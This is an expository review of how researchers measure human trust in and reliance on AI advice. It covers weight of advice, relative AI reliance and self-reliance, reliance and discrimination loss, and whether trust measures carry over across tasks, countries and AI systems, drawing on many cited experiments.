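To find out how much an AI changes decisions, researchers should measure the decisions, using weight of advice (WOA) for numbers and switching for choices. Questionnaire answers have an average correlation of 0.15 with behavior, which is far too low for them to replace either measure. To test whether people accept flawed reasoning, it makes more sense to insert errors and see who notices, since people who miss the errors may report as much trust as people shown none.

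Many studies need both a questionnaire and a behavioural measure. *Remotely seeing is believing*, a 2026 study of trust in cyber-physical systems, cites a review by Wischnewski and colleagues that recommends combining the two and measuring trust before, during and after use. If a new explanation raises stated trust but leaves weight of advice unchanged, people like the explanation, but it probably won't change what they decide.

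## How can a measure tell well-placed trust from misplaced trust?

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten yes-or-no questions and disagree with an AI on all ten. The AI is right on five. Ana switches to the AI's answer on the five it got right and ends up with ten correct answers. Ben switches on the five it got wrong and ends up with none. Both have an average WOA of 0.5, because WOA doesn't depend on which answers are correct.

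### Scoring good and bad advice separately

To tell Ana from Ben, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use two scores, which build on a proposal in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022):

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one / all cases where the person started wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one / all cases where the person started right and the AI was wrong

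Ana switched in all five cases where the AI was right and kept her own answer in all five where it was wrong, so she scores 5/5 = 1 on both measures. Ben scores 0/5 = 0 on both.

Many researchers use only final answers, counting how often people end up agreeing with right advice and disagreeing with wrong advice. This has the same weakness as the agreement fraction. Someone who ignores the AI and is right 80% of the time scores 80% on both counts if her errors are unrelated to the AI's. Her relative AI reliance is 0 and her relative self-reliance is 1, because she never switches her answer.

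Neither score means much without the other. A person who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will have a relative AI reliance of about 0.3 and a relative self-reliance of about 0.7. However often a person switches at random, the two scores add up to 1 on average, so people are telling good advice from bad only if the sum is above 1.

In an experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after they saw an AI's answer. Some participants also saw which words had influenced the AI.

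| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues interpret the self-reliance of 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the rates of switching suggest that they couldn't. Without explanations, people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they were reluctant to switch but hardly distinguished between the two. With explanations, they switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time. This gap is wider, although the evidence that explanations raised relative AI reliance (the rate of switching to right advice) is borderline (p = 0.05).

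Both scores leave out every case where the person and the AI agreed at first. Ana's scores would be the same if she had answered ten more questions and agreed with the AI on all of them from the start. Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons. If the person keeps the shared answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she abandons it, it is doubtful whether that should be called reliance. On questions with more than two options, the formulas also leave out cases where the person and the AI give different wrong answers.

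As a result, researchers may have few cases left. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a person on 80, with unrelated errors. Only 18 of the questions count towards her relative AI reliance and only 8 towards her relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this by choosing reviews so that the AI was wrong on half. But the AI's actual accuracy was about 86%, so participants had a much worse advisor than they would in practice.

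### When the AI agrees with the person

An AI can also influence people by agreeing with them. A doctor who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis may stop looking for alternatives once the AI gives the same one. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, try to include such cases by asking people how confident they are before and after the advice. If the doctor and the AI are both right, her reliance counts as appropriate only if her confidence rises. If both are wrong and she keeps her answer, it counts as appropriate only if her confidence falls.

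The table compares this rule with the two other approaches, which Raees and Papangelis set side by side in their review.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Using final answers only | Schemmer and colleagues | Campagner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Left out | Appropriate if confidence falls |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out | Appropriate |
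| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Lowers relative AI reliance | Not appropriate |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Raises relative AI reliance | Appropriate |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Lowers relative self-reliance | Not appropriate |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Raises relative self-reliance | Appropriate |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Left out | Not appropriate |
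| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out | Appropriate if confidence rises |

The three approaches differ only where the person and the AI start with the same answer, but this is often most cases. Of the 22 studies in the review, ten judge reliance from final answers, ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two use an older scheme that Campagner and colleagues develop further. Seven studies report that something they tried made reliance more appropriate, five report a negative effect, and six report no clear effect. Some of that disagreement may come from scoring the same answers differently.

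Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four experiments in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's output and then gave a final answer. They report 330 clinicians (the groups they describe add up to 314) and more than 15,000 decisions. Most of the data come from the endoscopy experiment.

| | Endoscopy | X-ray | ECG | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
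| Final agreement with the AI | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Improvement in the odds of a right answer | 1.21 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.06 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.59 |

The most useful of these measures is the influence index, which is how much agreement with the AI rises after people see its advice, corrected for chance agreement. Clinicians ended up agreeing with the AI about equally often on X-rays and MRI scans, but the index shows that the AI's advice had changed their answers on the X-rays and had no overall effect on their answers on the MRI scans.

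Self-anchoring bias compares how often clinicians rejected a correction from the AI with how often they accepted one. A value of 1 means they did both equally often. The radiologists reading MRI scans scored 6.94, so they rejected most of the AI's corrections. They had some reason to be sceptical, because the AI was right 80% of the time and they were right 79% of the time on their own.

The last two rows are harder to believe. Appropriate influence compares appropriate reliance with the level that chance would produce:

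appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − appropriate reliance) / (1 − appropriate reliance expected by chance)

A negative value is supposed to mean that clinicians used the AI worse than chance. The X-ray group scored −0.22, yet the AI doubled their odds of being right, although that improvement is uncertain with seven clinicians and twelve images. The conflict may arise because the chance calculation assumes that confidence always rises or falls, with equal probability. A radiologist who correctly diagnoses a torn ligament, sees the AI agree and stays equally confident therefore lowers the score, even though nothing has gone wrong.

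Campagner and colleagues also criticise relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because scores based on only some of the cases have wider margins of error. They prefer ratios that include the total number of cases. This probably helps less than they suggest. Their measure of automation bias, for example, still depends mainly on how often people accepted or rejected wrong advice after starting with the right answer, and the other cases add little information about that.

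### Can people know when the AI is wrong?

Any score based on the right answers can count a sensible decision as a mistake, such as accepting a rare wrong answer from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The same problem arises with AIs of ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no diagnoses. Sixty of the patients are ordinary, and the AI is right about 80% of them. Forty are unusual, and the AI is right about only 30%. The doctor can see which patients are unusual but has no other way to know who is right. Her best strategy is to follow the AI on ordinary patients and trust herself on unusual ones, which gives her 48 + 28 = 76 correct diagnoses.

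Even with this strategy, her relative AI reliance is only 0.8, since she accepts 48 of the AI's 60 correct answers. Her relative self-reliance is 0.7, since she rejects 28 of its 40 wrong ones. If she couldn't tell the two kinds of patient apart, her best strategy would be to follow the AI every time, and her relative self-reliance would be 0. Schemmer and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to score 1 on both, because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that people could spot.

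Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with the best available strategy instead of with perfect answers. They credit the idea to Fok and Weld, who distinguish grading people's strategy from grading their outcomes. The framework uses four quantities, which in this example are numbers of correct diagnoses:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it. Here it is 60, from always following the AI.
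- The benchmark is what a perfectly rational person could expect with the information available, or 76.
- The restricted benchmark is the most that a rational person could expect if she had to follow the AI as often as the real person did.
- The last quantity is the real person's own result.

The difference between the baseline and the benchmark is the most that people could gain by combining their judgement with the AI's. Guo and colleagues divide two kinds of loss by it:

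reliance loss = (benchmark − restricted benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (restricted benchmark − the person's result) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Two more doctors, Carla and Dev, show the difference.

| | Follows the AI on ordinary patients (of 60) | Follows the AI on unusual patients (of 40) | Expected correct diagnoses | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
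|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best strategy | 60 | 0 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 60 | 20 | 68 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dev | 52 | 8 | 68 | 0 | 0.5 |

Carla and Dev are equally accurate, but they need different help. Carla follows the AI 80 times when she should follow it 60 times, so she would benefit from trusting it less. Dev follows it as often as he should, but sometimes with the wrong patients, so he needs to learn which patients it gets wrong.

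Measuring loss in results also avoids penalizing people for harmless differences in how often they follow an AI. If a person and an AI were equally good at every kind of case, her reliance loss would be zero no matter how often she followed it.

### Old experiments, new explanations

Guo and colleagues used the framework to reanalyse three experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with an AI that was about as good as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve accuracy, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Designers should therefore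 help people recognise the AI's likely errors rather than lower their trust in general.

In another experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it than they were. Always following the AI would have beaten the average result in every group, and even a perfectly rational person would have gained almost nothing by also considering her own answer. The experiment could therefore show little about whether people can combine their judgement with an AI's.

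Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some gave a prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw it straight away. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. According to Guo and colleagues, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for an initial answer, as every WOA experiment does, may therefore help people rely on an AI about as often as they should without helping them choose the right cases.

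The framework's weak point is its benchmark, because researchers have to estimate what a rational person could have known. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treated the experiment's own data as complete knowledge. When every case is different, a benchmark built this way in effect contains the right answer to each one. Discrimination loss then includes errors that nobody could have foreseen, which is the problem the framework was meant to solve. Guo and colleagues also tried a more cautious benchmark, which groups similar cases and uses only what they have in common, and it supported the same conclusions.

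Both losses also become unstable when the baseline and the benchmark are close, as WOA does when the advice gap is small. If the best strategy had given 61 correct diagnoses instead of 76, falling eight short of it would have been a loss of 8 instead of 0.5. The framework covers only choices between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't apply to someone who settles on a price between the two. The optimal weight is the natural standard in that case.

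Campagner and colleagues object that the reliance measure of Guo and colleagues leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. That is a fair criticism of the reliance level, which is how often someone follows the AI when the two disagree. It doesn't apply to discrimination loss, which rises whenever people accept advice they had good reason to reject.

### The case for keeping weight of advice

Some researchers prefer WOA even though it doesn't distinguish Ana from Ben. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn and colleagues defend it with two experiments, with 1,511 participants in total. Participants first estimated how likely each of twelve speed-dating couples was to want a second date. They then went through the couples again and could revise each estimate after seeing the prediction of an AI that was about 79% accurate. Some received outcome feedback,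 which showed them after each revised estimate what had really happened. Some also saw explanations of the AI's predictions.

Outcome feedback raised WOA by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It improved accuracy less, reducing average error by about 0.16 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.05 in the other, where the change was not statistically significant. Explanations had no reliable effect on WOA or accuracy.

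To find out why accuracy had improved so little, Ahn and colleagues looked at extreme WOA values. Without feedback, people moved past the AI's prediction in 8.48% of cases and away from it in 3.17%. With feedback, these shares rose to 21.34% and 6.57%. Ahn and colleagues argue that both responses made people less accurate, which cancelled part of the benefit of following the AI more.

Moving away from the AI's prediction made people less accurate on average. The evidence against moving past it is weaker, because people's accuracy kept improving until WOA reached about 2. The way the researchers measured error could explain this. Suppose the AI correctly gives a couple a 70% chance of going on a second date. Someone who says 70% will be off by 42 percentage points on average, because the outcome counts as either 0% or 100%. Someone who says 90% will be off by only 34 points. Squared error,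 which the researchers used to calculate bonuses, favours the person who says 70%. So whether this kind of overshooting is a mistake depends on how we measure error.

The experiments also help to answer whether WOA falls after people see an algorithm make mistakes, which research on algorithm aversion had left open. Feedback raised WOA on average, but people tended to give the AI's next prediction less weight when following the last one had made their estimate worse.

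Ahn and colleagues make several arguments for WOA over scores based on correctness:

- WOA separates what the person does from how well the AI performs, whereas a score such as overreliance mixes the two.
- It records how far people move, including movement past the advice or away from it.
- Scores based on correctness assume that people can tell when an AI is wrong, and many experiments have found that they can't. In some tasks, people would do best to follow the AI every time.
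- It is easier to change how much people trust an AI than to control which of its answers are right.

The argument about separating the person from the AI is sound for overall accuracy, which can rise just because the AI improves. It is weaker for relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because researchers calculate the first from cases where the AI was right and the second from cases where it was wrong. If people react to right and wrong advice as before, making the AI right more often doesn't change either score. The framework of Guo and colleagues also addresses the objection about people who can't spot errors, because a rational person who couldn't spot them would follow whichever source was better.

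WOA still doesn't measure whether trust is well placed. Ahn and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they recommend using both kinds of measure. With numerical estimates, researchers can do this easily by calculating WOA separately for cases where the AI was closer to the truth than the person and cases where it was further away. An average of 0.6 in the former and 0.2 in the latter would show that people recognised good advice, which a single average of 0.4 would hide.

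### Learning whether to trust an assistant

Outcome feedback may matter even more when the advice comes from a chatbot that can argue for its answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. After each conversation, they answered that question again.

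In the third experiment, which had 420 participants, the assistant established a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer in all four or the wrong answer in all four. The researchers randomly chose which participants would learn the right answer after each conversation. The last question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and on that question the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Some participants saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. The table shows how many of those who had conversations switched to the wrong answer at the end.

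| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback (106 people) | 67% | 21% | < 0.001 |
| Without feedback (97 people) | 38% | 48% | 0.35 |

With feedback, people followed the previously accurate assistant 46 points more often than the previously inaccurate one (95% confidence interval roughly 29 to 63, if the two groups were about equal in size). Without feedback, they followed the previously inaccurate assistant 10 points more often, but this difference could easily be chance. Its interval runs from roughly 30 points in favour of the inaccurate assistant to 10 points in favour of the accurate one, so a small effect of the track record is still possible. There is strong evidence that feedback made the track record matter more (p < 0.001).

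The assistant was always wrong on the last question, so the figure of 67% doesn't show people following right advice. Because everyone started with the right answer, the share who kept it is their relative self-reliance. With feedback, this share was 33% among people whose assistant had been accurate and 79% among people whose assistant had not. By this measure, the people who had learned to trust a good assistant did worst.

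But their decision to follow the assistant was reasonable, even though it turned out badly. They had just seen it be right four times, including twice when they had disagreed with it. Their own confidence was a poor guide, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Relative self-reliance can't distinguish such a decision from gullibility. To show how well people's strategies worked, the experiment would need final questions on which the assistant was sometimes right.

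The first two experiments did include such questions. They used the same kind of conversation, but the last question was the one participants felt least sure about, chosen from either those they had got right or those they had got wrong. The assistant always disagreed with them on this question, so it was right about half the time. In the first experiment, 123 students received feedback, and 95% switched if the assistant had been right four times, 80% if it had been right twice and 61% if it had never been right. In the second, 128 students received no feedback, and 88% to 90% switched in every group.

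Feedback therefore affected how much people relied on the assistant but didn't help them tell its good advice from its bad advice. On the last question in the first experiment, 76% switched when the assistant was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be chance. In Guo and colleagues' terms, feedback can bring people's overall reliance closer to the level an assistant warrants and still leave them following it in the wrong cases.

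Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and people lose it rather than gain it. That fits the first two experiments, where a bad record lowered switching and a good one had little room to raise it. It fits the third less well, because 67% switched after feedback showed that the assistant was accurate, compared with 38% without feedback, though the assistant was equally accurate in both cases. This suggests that a good record can build trust when people start out sure of their own answers.

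In the fourth experiment, everyone received feedback and the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. On the last question, 90% switched to GPT-5's answer if it had been right four times, compared with 55% if it had been right twice. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference. One possible reason is that human advisors often explained even the right answers badly, so being right improved their reputation less.

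People were somewhat sensitive to bad arguments. When Jones and colleagues combined conversations from all four experiments in which the assistant's track record couldn't have affected the comparison, the assistant was more persuasive when it argued for the truth. This advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who started out 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for people who started out 90% confident. Most people who consult a chatbot are probably closer to 50%, since they tend to ask about things they don't already know.

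## Does a trust measure carry over to another AI system, task or population?

A hospital that has measured how much its doctors trust a skin-cancer AI may want to know whether the result holds for an X-ray AI. The answer depends on which kind of carryover the hospital means. Good experiences with the skin-cancer AI might make doctors trust the X-ray AI more. The doctors who give the most weight to one AI's advice might also give the most to the other's. Or the same score, such as a weight of advice (WOA) of 0.5, might reflect the same opinion of either AI.

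Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. Suppose three doctors have WOAs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for the skin AI and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the X-ray AI. Their rank order is the same, but this could be because some doctors are more sure of themselves than others, even if trust in one AI has no effect on trust in the other. The higher scores for the X-ray AI don't show that the doctors think better of it, because people tend to give more weight to advice at some distances from their own estimates than at others, and the X-ray AI's advice may fall at one of those distances. Trust in one AI could also affect trust in the other and change the rank order, for example if a failure by the skin AI made some doctors distrust all AI but didn't affect the others.

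### When does a score keep its meaning?

A score has measurement invariance across two systems or groups if people with the same trust get the same score in both, apart from random noise. For a statement in a questionnaire, we can write

answer = baseline + sensitivity × trust + noise

Sensitivity is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one point. If two AIs differ in baseline or sensitivity, someone who trusts both equally can still get different scores.

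The eight-statement scale that Giacchetta and colleagues used includes a statement that the system works quickly. Someone who trusts a fast AI and a slow one equally might rate both 4 on the other seven statements, but rate the fast one 5 and the slow one 2 on speed. Her average would be 4.13 for the fast AI and 3.75 for the slow one.

To check for invariance, researchers fit the equation to answers from both settings. They test whether the same statements group together, then whether the sensitivities match, and then whether the baselines match. If the sensitivities match, researchers can compare how strongly trust relates to something else, such as age. To compare average scores, they need the baselines to match too.

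Weight of advice (WOA) has no separate statements to compare, but researchers can run an equivalent check by changing something that ought to affect trust. For example, they could tell people in both settings that the advice is 60%, 75% or 90% accurate. If WOA starts at the same level and rises by the same amount in both settings, it probably means the same thing in each. If it rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in one and from 0.3 to 0.4 in the other, a difference of 0.1 reflects a larger change of opinion in the second setting. This assumes that people believe the stated figures equally in both settings, so researchers should also ask how accurate they think the advice is.

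### From one task to another

A preference for AI advice can reverse when the task changes. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave 436 Americans one of four tasks: matching a painting to its period, naming the city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in online posts, or guessing from census data whether someone earned at least $50,000. People answered on a slider, saw advice and answered again. The researchers told some people that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a human. Both groups got the same advice, based on the answers of about 50 earlier participants.

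| Task | Answers changed after "AI" advice | Answers changed after "human" advice |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Cities | 54.5% | 48.2% |
| Sarcasm | 34.0% | 39.8% |
| Income | 47.5% | 41.8% |

Among the answers that people changed, WOA did not differ significantly between the labels in any task. Each task had more than a thousand changed answers, so a large difference would probably have shown up. The label seems to have affected whether people used the advice, but not how far those who used it moved their answers.

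An average over all answers would hide this. If the WOA of changed answers averaged 0.8 for every task and label, the overall WOA for paintings would be 0.42 with the AI label and 0.37 with the human label. For sarcasm, it would be 0.27 with the AI label and 0.32 with the human label. A researcher who studied only paintings would report algorithm appreciation, and one who studied only sarcasm would report the opposite.

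Vodrahalli and colleagues attribute the reversal to participants' expectations. Participants thought an AI would beat the average person at every task except the sarcasm task, and they were more likely to change an answer if they thought the advice came from the better source. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because when the researchers repeated the painting task with a stated accuracy of 65% or 95% instead of 80%, the estimated effect of these expectations was about zero at 65% and negative at 95%.

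When someone's first answer already favoured the same option as the advice, the odds that they would change it were about 80% lower. A task on which people's first answers usually match the advice will therefore produce fewer changes, whatever people think of the advisor. For this reason, comparing the percentages down a column doesn't show whether people trust AI least on sarcasm. Comparing the labels within a task avoids this problem.

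Different people did each task, so the experiment can't show whether trust spreads from one task to another, or whether the people who trust more on one task also trust more on another. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied the spread of trust directly in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*. Their 32 participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted a household robot to do specific tasks, such as picking up a can or following a person. They watched it succeed at two tasks or fail at two, then rated the other tasks again. The researchers ran the same experiment with a simulated self-driving car.

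People's trust changed more for tasks of the same kind as those they had watched. After they watched the household robot, their trust ratings for a watched task differed by 0.28 points from those for other tasks of its kind, and by 1.78 points from those for tasks of a different kind. Trust gained from watching a success also carried over more to easier tasks than to harder ones. For the car, trust in the watched task differed by 1.25 points from trust in an easier task and by 2.43 points from trust in a harder one.

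Soh and colleagues conclude that trust also spread, more weakly, to tasks of a different kind, because the average change in ratings of those tasks was above zero. This part of the evidence is weak because they averaged the size of each change and ignored its direction. Small inconsistencies in people's answers would make that average positive even if no trust had spread.

Participants also filled in a general questionnaire about their trust in the robot. Its scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same kind and difficulty as those they had watched the robot do, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of a different kind. The general score therefore accounted for about 87% of the variation in trust for similar tasks and 25% to 36% for different ones. Participants probably had the tasks they had just watched in mind when they answered the "general" questions. Both measures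 were ratings, so the correlations don't show whether people would have relied on the robot.

Soh and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a function that gives a level of trust for each task. In one of their models, how much a success or failure at one task affects trust in another depends on how similar the two are:

similarity = exp(−d²)

Here d is the distance between two tasks on a map that the model learns from task descriptions. Similarity is 1 at distance 0 and falls to 0.02 at distance 2. These models predicted trust in tasks they had no ratings for better than models that gave the robot a single trust score for all tasks.

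The question matters more for chatbots because people use the same one to edit text, plan a trip and answer factual questions. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied trust within a single task or domain. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people's expectations of a multi-purpose AI depended on their earlier experiences with it, and people adjusted those expectations only cautiously from one task to the next. If that is typical, a trust score for a later task in a study partly reflects the earlier tasks, so researchers should randomise the task order.

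Researchers sometimes have to define a behavioural score differently for each task. In the study by Giacchetta and colleagues, people could match the AI more easily on images, where it sometimes suggested several labels, than on emails, where it gave only one. The researchers therefore repeated the image analysis using only the cases with a single label, which were about 64% of the total. This gives the score the same definition for both tasks, but the remaining images may be easier than average, since an AI presumably gives one label when it is sure.

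### From one country to another

In 2012, Mercier and colleagues reported that Japanese students followed advice more than French students did. In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Schultze and Chen (2025) doubt that culture was the reason. The questions included the year Marilyn Monroe died and the year the Empire State Building was finished, and the Japanese students' first answers were much less accurate than the French students'. People take more advice on questions they find hard, so the same difference could have appeared between any two groups who knew different amounts about American history.

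Schultze and Chen designed a task that requires no local knowledge. People estimate a region's annual rainfall from several imperfect measurements, then see the estimate of a simulated advisor who has other measurements of equal quality. The number of measurements each has determines the best weight on the advice. If the advisor has six and the person has three, the best weight is two thirds.

The task was first given to 83 German students to check that it produced the usual patterns of advice taking. A simpler version was then given to 149 German and 142 Chinese students. Average weight of advice was 0.44 in China and 0.37 in Germany. The most common response in China was to average the two estimates, while in Germany it was to ignore the advice. The two groups were about equally good at averaging their own measurements, so mathematical skill doesn't explain the difference.

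The researchers varied the quality of the advice in both countries, so their results also provide a rough version of the invariance check for WOA. The table shows the values that their statistical model implies.

| Person's measurements | Advisor's measurements | Best weight | WOA in China | WOA in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
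| 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

When the advisor goes from having half as many measurements as the person to having twice as many, the best weight rises by 0.33, while WOA rises by 0.12 in Germany and only 0.03 in China. If students in both countries judged the advice equally well, the same difference in WOA reflects a much larger difference in perceived quality in China than in Germany. The gap in WOA between the countries also varies from 0.03 to 0.12, depending on how many measurements the advisor has. Schultze and Chen didn't preregister these comparisons, and the evidence that the countries responded differently to the advisor's number of measurements is borderline (p = 0.04), so the check needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

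Confidence ratings can also be hard to compare across populations. The students' confidence rose by about the same amount after advice in both countries. Schultze and Chen warn that this similarity may not mean much, because earlier research found that people in many Asian countries give more extreme confidence ratings than Westerners do. One point on the scale might stand for a different change in confidence in each country.

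The difference of 0.07 between the countries is also small compared with the differences between studies within each country. According to Schultze and Chen, average WOA in published studies ranges from below 0.2 to almost 0.8 in Germany and from 0.24 to 0.65 in China. A company that measured WOA on one task in Germany and on another in China would learn very little about national differences. The variation between studies may also be why Bailey and colleagues found no effect of individualism in their meta-analysis.

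The relationships between measures may carry over better than the scores. Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated two of their tasks with about 200 people in the UK and 200 in Asia. In both places, as in the US, people were less likely to change an answer when they were confident in it and more likely to change it when the advice was confident. Expecting the source to be good at the task had a similar effect in the UK and the US, but the estimate for Asia was smaller and too imprecise to interpret.

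Results from laypeople may not apply to experts. Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy skin lesions, and gave them advice from a real model. The dermatologists changed 29.7% of their answers when told the advice came from an AI and 29.8% when told it came from a human. The estimated effect of their expectations had the opposite sign from the estimate for laypeople, but with so few dermatologists this could easily be noise.

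A change to an AI might also raise trust in one country and lower it in another. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 2,400 people in six countries chat with versions of GPT-4o that were more or less humanlike. Participants then rated their trust and played a trust game, in which they decided how many of 100 points to hand to the AI. (In the usual version of this game, the researchers multiply the points that a player hands over, and the recipient decides how many to return.)

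Across all six countries, people gave about the same number of points to the most and least humanlike versions, and the study was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations. But self-reported trust rose with humanlike design in Brazil and fell with one form of it in Japan. These country results are exploratory and rest on about 100 people per version. The researchers estimated three effects on six outcomes in each of six countries, or 108 effects, so we would expect about five significant results by chance.

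Comparing versions within each country removes one source of bias. If Brazilians tend to rate every version a point higher than Japanese people do, the differences between versions stay the same. This comparison doesn't help if people in one country use more of the scale, because that stretches the differences too. Points in a game avoid the wording of a rating scale, but they also depend on people's generosity and attitude to risk, which may vary between countries.

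### From the laboratory to a game show

Most WOA experiments involve little or no money. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, found a comparison in a Norwegian television show that works much like a judge-advisor experiment. Contestants estimate quantities such as how many metres a cow walks in a day, and can win up to about $10,000 by coming closer to the truth than the viewers' average estimate. Three times per show, they can get advice from friends and family, celebrities or viewers in their home town, and then revise their answer.

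Across 144 answers from 49 contestants, average WOA was 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.64), well above the laboratory average of 0.39. Within the show, the amount at stake in the final round had no correlation with WOA. That result is imprecise (the interval runs from −0.31 to 0.32) and compares large stakes only with other large stakes, so people may still take more advice when more is at stake.

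Other differences between the show and the laboratory could explain the higher figure. Contestants asked for the advice, answered in public and often had the advisors standing in front of them. The advice usually combined several people's opinions. Contestants also only had to beat the viewers' average, so they weren't trying to minimise their error.

A WOA this high may not require real stakes. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite an experiment by Pálfi and colleagues in which general practitioners estimated the chance of cancer in hypothetical patients, with nothing at stake for anyone. The doctors gave an algorithm's advice an average weight of 0.54.

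### How stable is one person's score?

We can expect people to keep their rank order on WOA with a new AI only if their WOA doesn't vary at random from day to day. Within a single session, WOA is fairly consistent. In the comparison of China and Germany, differences between people accounted for about 26% of the variation in WOA, after allowing for country and the number of measurements. A single answer is therefore a poor measure of a person's WOA, but by the formula for Cronbach's alpha, the average of twelve such answers would have a reliability of about 0.81.

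A measure that is consistent within an hour may not be consistent over weeks. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) had 39 people do the same task twice, two weeks apart. On each of 153 trials, people chose between two colours after seeing the true odds and a video of a human adviser, who was sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. The share of trials on which people followed the advice had an intraclass correlation below 0.5 between the two sessions. This correlation is 1 if everyone gets the same score both times and about 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second.

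WOA for an AI may be more stable than this, because in this study the adviser's intentions kept changing, the choices were binary, and participants did one session in a brain scanner and the other wearing electrodes. But the result shows that even 153 answers per person don't guarantee a stable score.

Low stability also limits what a comparison of two AIs can show. If WOA for each AI had a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation between them would be only about 0.5 even if people's true rank order were the same for both. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the rank order had changed. To avoid this, researchers should measure each person twice with each AI and check whether scores for different AIs correlate less than repeated scores for the same AI.

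Some differences in how much advice people take seem to last, though they may not be differences in trust. Across three studies with 793 people, Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich (2018) found that people who scored higher on agency, a personality dimension, took less advice because they thought themselves more competent. Such people might have a low WOA with every AI they tried. Their rank order would then carry over from one AI to another because of their confidence in themselves.

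### From one AI system to another

Giving the same people several AIs removes the differences between samples, but an AI's score can still depend on which other advisors are present. Liu and Sinchaisri show why in the model behind their forecasting experiment. Let r be how precise a person thinks an AI is, relative to her own estimate. For two AIs, A and B,

weight on A when it is the only advisor = r_A / (1 + r_A)

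weight on A when B also gives advice = r_A / (1 + r_A + r_B)

If a person thinks AIs A and B are each as precise as she is, A's weight is 0.5 when she sees only A's advice and 0.33 when she also sees B's, though her opinion of A is the same.

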